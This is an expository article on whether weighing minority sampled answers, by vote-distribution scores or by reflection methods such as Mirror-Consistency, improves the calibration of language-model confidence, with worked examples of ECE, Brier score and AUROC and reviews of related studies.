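# Whether considering minority answers improves the calibration of language model confidence

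## Sampled answers, majority votes and calibration

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question more than once. Developers can ask it the question many times, return the most common answer, and attach a confidence score, usually the fraction of samples that agree. Calibration is how closely such scores match how often the answers are right. For example, if a system gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers and eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Good calibration helps users decide which answers to trust and which to check. The system normally ignores the losing answers after the vote. Several research groups have asked whether confidence in the winning answer becomes better calibrated when the system also weighs the losing answers or the reasoning behind them.

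### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At a temperature near zero, sampling almost always picks the most probable token, while at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Because every token affects the ones after it, a single unusual token early in a calculation can change the rest.

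For problems that take several steps, researchers usually prompt the model to write out its working before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). A reasoning path is one sampled chain of these steps, ending in an answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 60-mile bicycle trip. The rider stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding from Google's PaLM-540B model produced 60 − 20 = 40, which ignores the position of the second stop. Two sampled paths reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

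Self-consistency, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, samples several reasoning paths independently and returns the answer that the most paths reach. If the *m* samples end in answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the method picks

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

where **1**(·) equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The usual name for the winner is the majority answer, even when it has less than half of the votes. Any other sampled answer is a minority answer. The reasoning paths themselves do not appear in the formula; once a path has delivered its answer, the method throws it away.

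The hypothesis behind the vote is that correct paths, however varied, agree on their final answer more than mistaken ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, voting over forty samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model had assigned to the whole path. That gave 74.1%, practically the same as plain counting, because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect paths. The vote counts therefore contained information about correctness that the probabilities of single paths did not.

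### The vote share as confidence

Suppose that of ten sampled paths for the bicycle question, seven end in 25, two in 40 and one in 45 (the counts are invented). The majority answer is 25, with a vote share of 0.7. Using the vote share as confidence means treating it as a 70% chance that 25 is correct.

The 70% vote share estimates how often the model would answer 25 if asked again. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.14 for ten samples. The voting procedure doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct 70% of the time in cases like this one. Only a comparison with known answers can establish that.

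In an early comparison on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the percentage of samples that agreed with the final answer, and suggested that this percentage could serve as an "uncertainty estimate". At OpenAI, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked four of the company's models short factual questions, repeating each question 100 times. In every model, accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer, and for o1-preview, the best calibrated, accuracy roughly equalled that frequency. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, a form of verbalized confidence, the models gave figures that were consistently too high.

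### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The standard definition comes from work on image and text classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, count a system as perfectly calibrated when

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A system is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the fraction of its answers that are correct, and underconfident when it is lower. If answers with a vote share of 0.7 are right 55% of the time, the system is overconfident at that level, and if they are right 90% of the time, it is underconfident. Calibration can only be measured over a set of questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A system can be well calibrated on trivia but not on algebra.

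To draw a reliability diagram, the analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the fraction correct on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

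Where vote shares fall on such a diagram depends heavily on the model and on how it answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations, taking the vote share from 50 samples per question. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, lay close to the diagonal when they answered directly. Models trained further as assistants often fell below it.

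Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for the good results. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its prediction error, and training tends to make such easy improvements. This explanation applies only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. With chain-of-thought reasoning it usually cannot, because the answer depends on steps it has yet to produce. Self-consistency relies on chain-of-thought reasoning, and most models in use are post-trained assistants rather than base models, so the theory does not imply good calibration in the settings where vote share is used most.

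Models can also be underconfident, as base models were when they reasoned step by step through GSM8K. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often won only a weak plurality of the samples. Lowering confidence further because of the minority answers would have made calibration worse.

### Three measures on ten invented answers

Most papers on this subject report one or more of three numbers, all of which can be computed from a small invented example. In the example, a system answers ten questions. Five of its majority answers have a vote share of 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have a vote share of 0.6, and two of those are correct.

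**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The 0.9 bin has an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1, and the 0.6 bin has an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

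**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *cᵢ* and the outcome *yᵢ*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The four correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.6, the two correct answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225, where lower is better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the measure for rain forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

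**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\Bigr]$$

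Six correct answers (*n*₊) and four wrong ones (*n*₋) make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, and the two tie in 10. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Now keep the ten answers exactly as they are and change only the confidence scores. The ECE column uses ten bins of equal width.

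| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9, and 0.4 in place of 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for each correct answer, 0.95 for each wrong one | 0.374 | 0.361 | 1.00 |

Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4 corrects the calibration without changing the ranking. Recalibration makes the same kind of adjustment, but in practice the analyst fits it on held-out questions. Giving every answer 0.6, the overall accuracy, also brings ECE to zero, but the score then can't distinguish good answers from bad, and the Brier score is worse than the overconfident system's original one. By contrast, confidence in the last row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a user who trusted the answers scored 0.95 would be wrong every time. Brier had already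 warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies without being useful, since a useful forecaster must also give probabilities near 0 and 1.

The Brier score depends on both properties and can be split into terms that measure them separately. For the original scores, 0.225 = 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240. The 0.025 is miscalibration, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The 0.040 is subtracted because the scores separate a group that is 80% correct from one that is 40% correct. The 0.240 is accuracy times error rate, 0.6 × 0.4, which does not depend on the confidence scores. A method that changes the answers can therefore change the Brier score, as well as ECE, through accuracy alone.

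Researchers have defensible reasons for choosing different measures, but the choice limits what their results can establish. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, prefer the Brier score because ECE is sensitive to the size of the bins. In the last row of the table, using twenty bins instead of ten would change ECE from 0.374 to 0.386. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, use AUROC because they argue that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that vote shares are coarse (with two samples, a vote share can only be 0.5 or 1). Across three reasoning models, they found that the AUROC of the vote share on mathematics tasks rose from 0.71 with two samples to 0.79 with eight. This is a gain in discrimination, but calibration could have improved or worsened.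 The correlation that Wang and colleagues saw between agreement and accuracy doesn't establish calibration either, because it would still hold if every vote share were twenty points too high.

### Counting dissent and examining it

"Considering" the minority answers may mean only using their counts. A vote share of 0.7 does this crudely, since it is one minus the share of dissent. On the bicycle question, the vote share would be 0.7 whether the three dissenting samples all gave 40 or gave three different numbers. Some scores use the whole vote distribution to tell such cases apart. Both methods use the answers only as labels, so replacing 25, 40 and 45 with A, B and C would not change the result.

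A system can also examine the minority answers instead of only counting them. In a step known as reflection, it asks the model to compare or criticise these answers or the reasoning paths that led to them. On the bicycle question, a competent comparison would find that the path to 40 never uses the position of the second stop, a reason to discount those two votes that can't be found in the vote counts. On another question, it might find that the minority paths include something relevant that the majority paths omit. Reflection requires extra calls to the model, and the model may misjudge the comparison. Reflection can also change which answer is selected, whereas a score computed from the counts can leave the majority answer in place and change only the confidence.

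One view is that counting sampled answers is enough, because scores based on their distribution are on average better calibrated than the confidence a model states. The results of Lyu and colleagues support this view. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mirror-Consistency* that majority voting discards information about the model's uncertainty contained in the minority responses, and that the model should examine disagreements as they arise. A more sceptical view is that disagreement among one model's answers is too weak a check, whether counted or examined, since the model can repeat the same mistake in every sample and leave no disagreement to use. This concern is relevant to the subject of *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of agreement as a confidence signal.

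## The case for counting minority answers without re-reading them

The vote share already falls with every dissenting vote, and counting answers without re-reading them keeps the samples independent. Independent samples show how the model would answer if asked again, which is no longer true once the model reads its earlier answers before writing the next one. Independent samples can also run in parallel, and turning them into a confidence score takes a line of arithmetic and no further calls to the model. Where the vote share is too coarse, other formulas can use more of the information in the same counts.

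### What independent samples measure

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, explain why independent samples give an unbiased estimate of how often a model would repeat an answer. If the model answers 25 to the bicycle question with probability 0.7, and each new sample scores 1 when it repeats 25 and 0 otherwise, the expected score is 0.7. The repeat rate over several samples is noisy, but it doesn't systematically overestimate or underestimate that probability.

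This holds for an answer fixed before the count. When the majority answer is chosen from the same count, chance slightly inflates its share. If a model answers 25 with probability 0.7 and 40 with probability 0.3, the winning share averages 0.79 over two samples and 0.71 over ten. Zollo and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing one answer first, then counting how many further samples repeat it.

Even a perfect estimate of the repeat probability is not an estimate of correctness. Let *C* be the confidence that the system reports, *S* the probability that the model would repeat the answer, and *Z* the outcome, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. At each level of confidence,

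$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\,\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\,\bigr| + \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\,\bigr|$$

The left side is the miscalibration. Better sampling can shrink the first term on the right. The last term is the gap between how often the model repeats its answers and how often they are correct, and more counting does not change it. When a wrong answer is the model's most likely one, extra samples only make it more certain to win, as *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out. So this view needs evidence that repeat rates are close to accuracy in practice.

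### Five scores from one set of votes

If 25 wins seven of ten votes on the bicycle question, the other three may all go to 40 (7-3), split between 40 and 45 (7-2-1), or go to three different answers (7-1-1-1). In the scores below, *m* is the number of samples, *k* is the number of distinct answers, *n*₁ ≥ *n*₂ ≥ … are their vote counts, and *pᵢ* = *nᵢ*/*m* are their shares. Lyu and colleagues compared the first three scores. The last two come from *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024).

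| Score | Formula | 7-3 | 7-2-1 | 7-1-1-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (vote share) | $p_1$ | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | $1 + \frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| First-second distance | $p_1 - p_2$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Distinct answers | $1 - k/m$ | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise comparison | $\prod_{j \ge 2} \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_j}$ | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

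Two of the scores rise from left to right, two fall, and agreement stays constant. The scores move differently because each is based on a different assumption about what minority answers mean.

Agreement assumes that only the amount of dissent matters. First-second distance assumes that the danger lies in the strongest rival: three votes for 40 may reflect a mistake or an insight that the model reaches regularly, while three unrelated answers look like slips. It has a statistical reading too. The distance estimates the margin between the model's most likely answer and the runner-up, and *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over *K* independent samples returns the most likely answer with probability at least

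$$1 - (A - 1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

where *γ* is that margin and *A* the number of possible answers. If the shares in the table were the model's true probabilities, a fresh vote of forty samples would return 25 with probability at least 0.96, 0.99 and 0.998 respectively. A large distance means a secure winner, though not necessarily a correct one.

The distinct-answer score treats variety as a sign of confusion and ignores how many votes each answer has. With ten votes, a 5-5 split and a 9-1 split both score 0.8, and a unanimous vote scores only 0.9. Pairwise comparison compares the majority answer with each rival separately, calculates the majority answer's share of the votes cast for the two, and multiplies those shares together. Three rivals with one vote each lower the score slightly more than one rival with three votes.

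Entropy is the hardest to interpret. It measures how evenly the votes spread, and plain entropy is higher for 7-1-1-1 than for 7-3, which would mean less confidence in the scattered case. Lyu and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers given, which reverses the order. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) instead divides by a constant based on all the responses the model could have given. With five possible responses, the three cases would have confidence scores of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.42, so the scattered vote would again have the lowest confidence.

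An example that Lyu and colleagues use to motivate the richer scores shows the same instability. It compares two distributions over ten answers. In one, the leader has 50% and the runner-up 49%. In the other, the leader has 50% and nine rivals share the rest equally. Agreement is 50% for both, while the other two scores rank them in opposite orders. First-second distance is 0.01 for the near-tie and 0.44 for the scattered vote, and the entropy score is about 0.67 and 0.22, respectively.

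*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), which studies votes by human annotators, uses a demanding standard under which every option's share of the votes must match its chance of being right. Among questions that split 7-2-1, the leading answer would be correct 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%. If a model's votes met that standard, the majority answer would be right 70% of the time in all three of the cases above, and how the other votes were split would add nothing. A confidence of 0.4, taken from the gap between the top two shares, would be too low. The four scores other than agreement can therefore improve calibration only where the vote shares don't match the chances of being right, and only if they move confidence in the right direction.

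The formulas partly determine that direction. First-second distance and pairwise comparison can never exceed the vote share, while the distinct-answer score is never more than 1/*m* below the vote share and is often well above it. Swapping one score for another therefore largely raises or lowers confidence across the board.

All five also assume that a question has one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) varied the number of valid answers from one to six and found that accuracy rose and confidence fell as the number increased. If a question asks for any prime below ten, a model that answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn is always right but appears uncertain because its answers differ.

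### The early evidence

Lyu and colleagues ran the broadest early test. They used eleven models: three sizes of LLaMA, two versions of Mistral-7B, three of Olmo-7B, and OpenAI's Codex, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The nine datasets covered mathematics word problems, questions that need several facts, robot planning and family relationships. For each question they drew forty samples at a temperature of 0.4, under five prompt styles, and scored the majority answer. They compared this with using the probability of the generated text, the probability the model gave to "True" when judging its own answer, and verbalized confidence in words or percentages.

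Vote-based scores did better than the alternatives in almost every comparison. For GPT-4, the Brier score was between 0.114 and 0.119 depending on the vote-based score, against 0.154 for the better form of verbalized confidence. For Codex, it was 0.151 for agreement and 0.179 for the best alternative. On the open models, Lyu and colleagues compared votes only with text probabilities, which are a weak baseline. For Olmo-7B, the Brier score was 0.202 with votes and 0.514 with text probabilities. Because the Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration, we can't tell from these margins how much of the advantage was calibration.

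Which vote-based score was used mattered less than using votes at all. Agreement was best for Codex and for most of the open models, while entropy and first-second distance were better for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, by at most 0.016. Lyu and colleagues suspected that this difference came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer, but they could check this on only one pair of Olmo models. In that pair, the extra training worsened agreement's Brier score from 0.239 to 0.268. Nakkiran and colleagues later found a similar effect in models built on Mistral-7B, where the version trained on preferences was clearly miscalibrated and the version trained only to imitate example answers was closer to the base model. If preference training makes vote shares too high, scores that are lower than the vote share should do better after it, which fits the results for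 the two GPT models.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, Brier scores usually stopped improving after 15 to 20 samples, and three to five samples gave much of the benefit.

Wang, Song and colleagues tested only mathematics questions, drawing sixteen samples per question from models in the Mistral and LLaMA2 families. GSM8K questions require a number, while MathQA questions are multiple choice, and this difference turned out to matter. The table gives the ECE for two of the models.

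| Score | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MathQA | Mixtral-8×7B-Inst, GSM8K | Mixtral-8×7B-Inst, MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 0.092 | 0.331 | 0.075 | 0.128 |
| Agreement | 0.148 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.248 | 0.052 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Model's probability of "True" | 0.127 | 0.350 | 0.195 | 0.273 |

Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the distinct-answer score's very poor results on MathQA to the multiple-choice format. With five options and sixteen samples, the score can't drop below 0.69, even when the model is guessing. The rest of the pattern seems to depend on whether a score moves confidence up or down. On GSM8K, the score that is usually highest did best and the one that is usually lowest did worst, as expected if vote shares there were too low. For Mistral-7B on MathQA, the order reversed. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly report that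 assistant models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems.

All three vote-based scores in these comparisons assign confidence to the same majority answers, so differences in accuracy can't produce the differences in ECE. But the Brier scores differ less. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the distinct-answer score cut ECE from 0.148 to 0.092 but barely changed the Brier score (0.186 against 0.185). A loss in discrimination apparently offset the gain in calibration. Recalibration on held-out questions could have raised the vote shares without that loss.

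No score was best in every case. Huang and colleagues applied the same five scores to answers produced with reflection and to twenty ordinary samples per question from GSM8K. On the ordinary samples, the entropy score had the worst ECE of the five for GPT-3.5-turbo (0.291) and nearly the best for Qwen-turbo (0.104), whose vote shares were overconfident. A developer with no labelled questions can't know in advance which result to expect.

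### Votes from reasoning models

Those models are old, and none had the long training in step-by-step reasoning that is now standard. Newer evidence on reasoning models still favours counting for calibration. Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two mathematics and three question-answering datasets, 36 combinations in all. They measured how often 100 fresh samples repeated a given answer and compared this with verbalized confidence, which they elicited with the best of ten prompts.

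The repeat rate had an average ECE of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.268 and 0.635 for verbalized confidence. On mathematics, its ECE of 0.037 matched that of a method trained on correct answers. On question answering, its ECE was 0.144, much better than the 0.401 of verbalized confidence but still a large error if the rate is read as a probability.

The same work weakens the objection that sampling takes too much compute. Zollo and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate the repeat rate from a single answer, using as few as two samples for each unlabelled training question. The predictor's ECE averaged 0.083, slightly better than that of drawing 100 samples at the time of use, although its AUROC was only 0.685.

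Other recent results are more mixed. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Reasoning improved the ECE of sampled agreement in all sixteen model-dataset pairs that allowed the comparison, and with reasoning, agreement had the lowest ECE of three measures in thirteen of them. But the ECE could still be high. For one small Gemma model on a hard test, reasoning lowered it only from 0.752 to 0.542. In mathematical reasoning, *DirEAG* (2026) found that agreement-based scores still ranked answers well but did not consistently give calibrated probabilities, so counting seems more reliable for ranking answers than for estimating how likely they are to be correct.

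### Adding the model's stated confidence

If the prompt asks the model to state its confidence with each answer, that confidence can also be used without re-reading the responses. Del and colleagues studied sampling combined with stated confidence in three reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Their 17 tasks covered mathematics (three), science and related subjects, or STEM (eight), and subjects they group as humanities, including law, history and business (six). They generated ten samples per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from these to simulate taking fewer samples.

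For each set they computed the vote share and the average stated confidence of the samples that had reached the majority answer. The combined score is the plain average of the two:

$$\text{combined} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{vote share}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average stated confidence})$$

The table gives the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Tasks | Signal | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
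|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Vote share | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| STEM | Vote share | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Vote share | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
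| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two samples beat either signal alone from eight. Compared with the stated confidence of a single sample, adding a second sample and averaging raised AUROC by 0.129 in mathematics and by 0.064 in each of the other groups. Higher accuracy can't explain this gain, because Del and colleagues pick an answer at random when two samples disagree, so two samples are on average no more accurate than one.

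The likely reason is that two votes can only agree or disagree. That leaves large groups of questions tied, and the stated confidence can rank the questions within each group. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals ranked questions least alike when there were few samples, and more alike as samples were added. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as neither was zero.

The mathematics figure should be discounted because one of its tasks has just 60 problems, from the AIME competition, and its gain of 0.231 is highly uncertain. The gains on the other two mathematics tasks, which are larger, were 0.068 and 0.090, much closer to those in other subjects.

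More importantly, every figure in the table measures discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than calibration. Neither signal is a reliable probability of being correct, and averaging the two doesn't produce one. Answers with a combined score of 0.9 might be right 70% of the time or 99% of the time, and the study gives no way to tell which. Recalibrating on held-out questions could turn the score into a probability, which would be more informative if the score ranks answers better.

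The results of Del and colleagues also seem at odds with those of Zollo and colleagues, who found that stated confidence did far worse than repeat rates. In Del and colleagues' study, stated confidence beat the vote share at every budget in all three groups, though the vote share did better on law and the AIME problems. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, but the most important difference is that Zollo and colleagues drew 100 samples and Del and colleagues at most eight. Del and colleagues also averaged stated confidence over the samples that reached the majority answer, so their measure already depends partly on the vote.

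Del and colleagues made one comparison that bears on re-reading. They had the model review its full reasoning in a separate pass and judge how likely its answer was to be correct. In mathematics, the best of three prompts for this reached an AUROC of 0.738, while a second independent sample and a simple average reached 0.842. Answering again was therefore more useful than checking, for roughly the compute of one more run. However, the model read only one reasoning path when judging and never saw a competing answer.

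## The case for reflecting on disagreement during sampling

Mirror-Consistency, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, shows the model a rival answer whenever a new sample disagrees with the majority so far. The argument for this method is that an answer that still leads after repeated comparisons deserves more trust than an ordinary majority answer, which the model never compared with its rivals.

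### One question through three rounds

Like self-consistency, Mirror-Consistency has the model answer the same question repeatedly. The software compares each new answer with the current majority answer. If they match, sampling continues. If they differ, the model sees both solutions, looks for the source of the disagreement and writes a short checklist of likely errors. It then generates its next answer with the checklist in the prompt, and the software updates the vote count. The most frequent answer becomes the final answer, and the confidence score is based on the votes.

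As an invented example, suppose a baker makes 48 rolls, sells a quarter of them in the morning and sells half of the remainder in the afternoon. How many are left? After the morning, 36 rolls remain, so the correct answer is 18. A hasty solver might calculate the afternoon's sales as half of the original 48 and get 12.

| Step | Prompt | Answer | Votes so far | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
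| Start | Question | 18 | 18: one | The model draws a second answer |
| Round 1 | Question | 12 | 18: one; 12: one | The model compares 18 with 12 and writes "check that the afternoon's half comes from the 36 remaining rolls" |
| Round 2 | Question and checklist | 18 | 18: two; 12: one | The answers match, so the model does not reflect |
| Round 3 | Question | 36 | 18: two; 12: one; 36: one | The model compares 18 with 36 and writes "check that the afternoon's sales have been subtracted" |

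After three rounds of sampling, the leading answer is 18, with a vote share of 0.5. The model will generate the next answer from a prompt that includes a warning against stopping too early.

Now suppose that the first answer had been 12 and the second 18. A careful model would write a checklist based on the word "remainder", which would steer later samples to 18. A less careful model might favour the answer already in the lead and write "check that both fractions refer to the full batch of 48". Later samples would then tend towards 12, and the wrong answer's vote share would rise. The method works only if the model writes the first kind of checklist much more often than the second.

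### The results on GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo

Huang and colleagues tested calibration on 768 questions from GSM8K and 768 from SVAMP, another collection of arithmetic word problems. They sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.4. With one comparison for each answer after the first, this took 19 calls to the model, so they used 20 independent samples as the baseline. They report that Mirror-Consistency improved both accuracy and calibration.

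The calibration test used the five vote-based scores described above for both methods. With two models and two datasets, this gave 20 comparisons of ECE. Mirror-Consistency had lower ECE in 16 and higher ECE in four.

Reflection won 16 of 20 comparisons, but the comparisons aren't independent, so the result is weaker evidence than 16 heads in 20 coin tosses. A fair coin would produce at least that many heads only about 0.6% of the time. Here, the five scores for each pairing of model and dataset come from the same votes, so if reflection happens to suit one model on one dataset, it may win five comparisons at once. The experiment has only four independent pairings, and without confidence intervals a reader can't tell how many of the 16 differences exceed sampling noise.

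The baseline also matches the number of calls but not the number of answers, which affects several of the scores. Three distinct answers give a distinct-answer score of 0.70 among ten samples and 0.85 among twenty. Chance, by contrast, inflates the winner's vote share slightly more among ten samples than among twenty (to 0.62 against 0.59 for a model evenly split between two answers). Some of the change in ECE could therefore come from halving the sample rather than from reflection. Ten independent samples would have been a useful second baseline.

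The result has three other limitations. Mirror-Consistency includes no ablation that removes only the reflection step, so the improvement can't be credited to reflection in particular. It also reports no Brier scores or AUROC values, so the lower ECE might have come with worse discrimination, as apparently happened for the distinct-answer score on Mistral-7B. Finally, the method can change which answer is selected, so an unknown part of the ECE gain may come from higher accuracy.

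The order of the solutions in the prompt raises a further doubt, because the majority answer is always "Solution 1" and the dissenting one comes after it. Language models choosing between candidates often favour the first. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) gave models eight of their own solutions and asked them to pick the best. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, picked the first about three-quarters of the time. If GPT-3.5-turbo had even a mild preference for the first solution, it would often keep the majority answer because of its position. Randomising the order would have removed the problem.

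GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo are also old models that made far more mistakes on grade-school arithmetic than current ones do. A model that gets nearly every question right produces few disagreements for the method to use. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that a model's wrong answers are more likely to match each other when it reasons at length, which would make useful disagreements even rarer.

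Later studies have tested procedures close to Mirror-Consistency, though none discussed here reran the algorithm itself. They are most useful for distinguishing between the ways it might work. Comparing answers could expose those that the model changes easily, or it could lead the model to correct its errors. The checklist might help simply because changing the prompt produces more varied samples. Or it might pull later samples towards one answer, raising that answer's vote share whether or not it is right.

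### What surviving a challenge is worth

The argument for extra trust holds only if right answers survive comparison more often than wrong ones. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, measured something close to this at Microsoft Research. They had two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, answer 327 questions once, then confronted each answer with 17 challengers. These were 15 other models, the model's original version, and its critique of itself.

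When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the correct answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 25.1%. When the model was wrong and the challenger right, Qwen3-8B ended on the correct answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma-2 93.2%. Abbasloo and Cheng describe this as close to unconditional surrender.

Even so, the figures give some support to the idea behind Mirror-Consistency. Qwen3-8B kept right answers in 53.3% of cases, and it can have kept wrong ones in at most 15.9% (the cases in which it did not move to the correct answer). Survival was therefore at least 3.4 times as common for right answers. By Bayes' rule,

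$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{survives})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{survives})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

so an answer with a 60% chance of being right before the challenge would have about an 83% chance after surviving it. Defeat would be much less informative. An answer that gave way would fall from 60% to about 45% for Qwen3-8B, and only to about 55% for Gemma-2, because both models abandon so many correct answers.

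This calculation is too favorable to reflection in one respect, because it assumes that the challenger is right whenever the model is wrong. Two samples from the same model can both be wrong, and the model may easily keep a mistaken majority answer after comparing it with a worse one. In the baker example, it could choose 12 over 36.

Models also differ greatly in how readily they change their answers when questioned. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked models "Are you sure?" after each of 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, without offering a counterargument. Gemini 3 Pro kept most of its correct answers and corrected some wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with about as many correct answers as it started with. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 67. When a model like GPT-5.2 drops an answer, this mostly reflects a general tendency to back down when questioned, so a confidence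 score based on whether answers survive questioning would mean something different for each model.

Counting votes may also identify many of the fragile answers that comparison is supposed to find. *Jagged Judges* (2026) had nine frontier models act as judges and then put pressure on their verdicts. The size of the initial majority was the best of three predictors of which verdicts would shift, with an average absolute correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for a single judge's consistency over repeated runs. The better predictor needed nine different models, which self-consistency doesn't have, but both results suggest that a close vote identifies many of the answers that would change under pressure. Reflection improves confidence only to the extent that it finds fragile answers among those that won by a wide margin.

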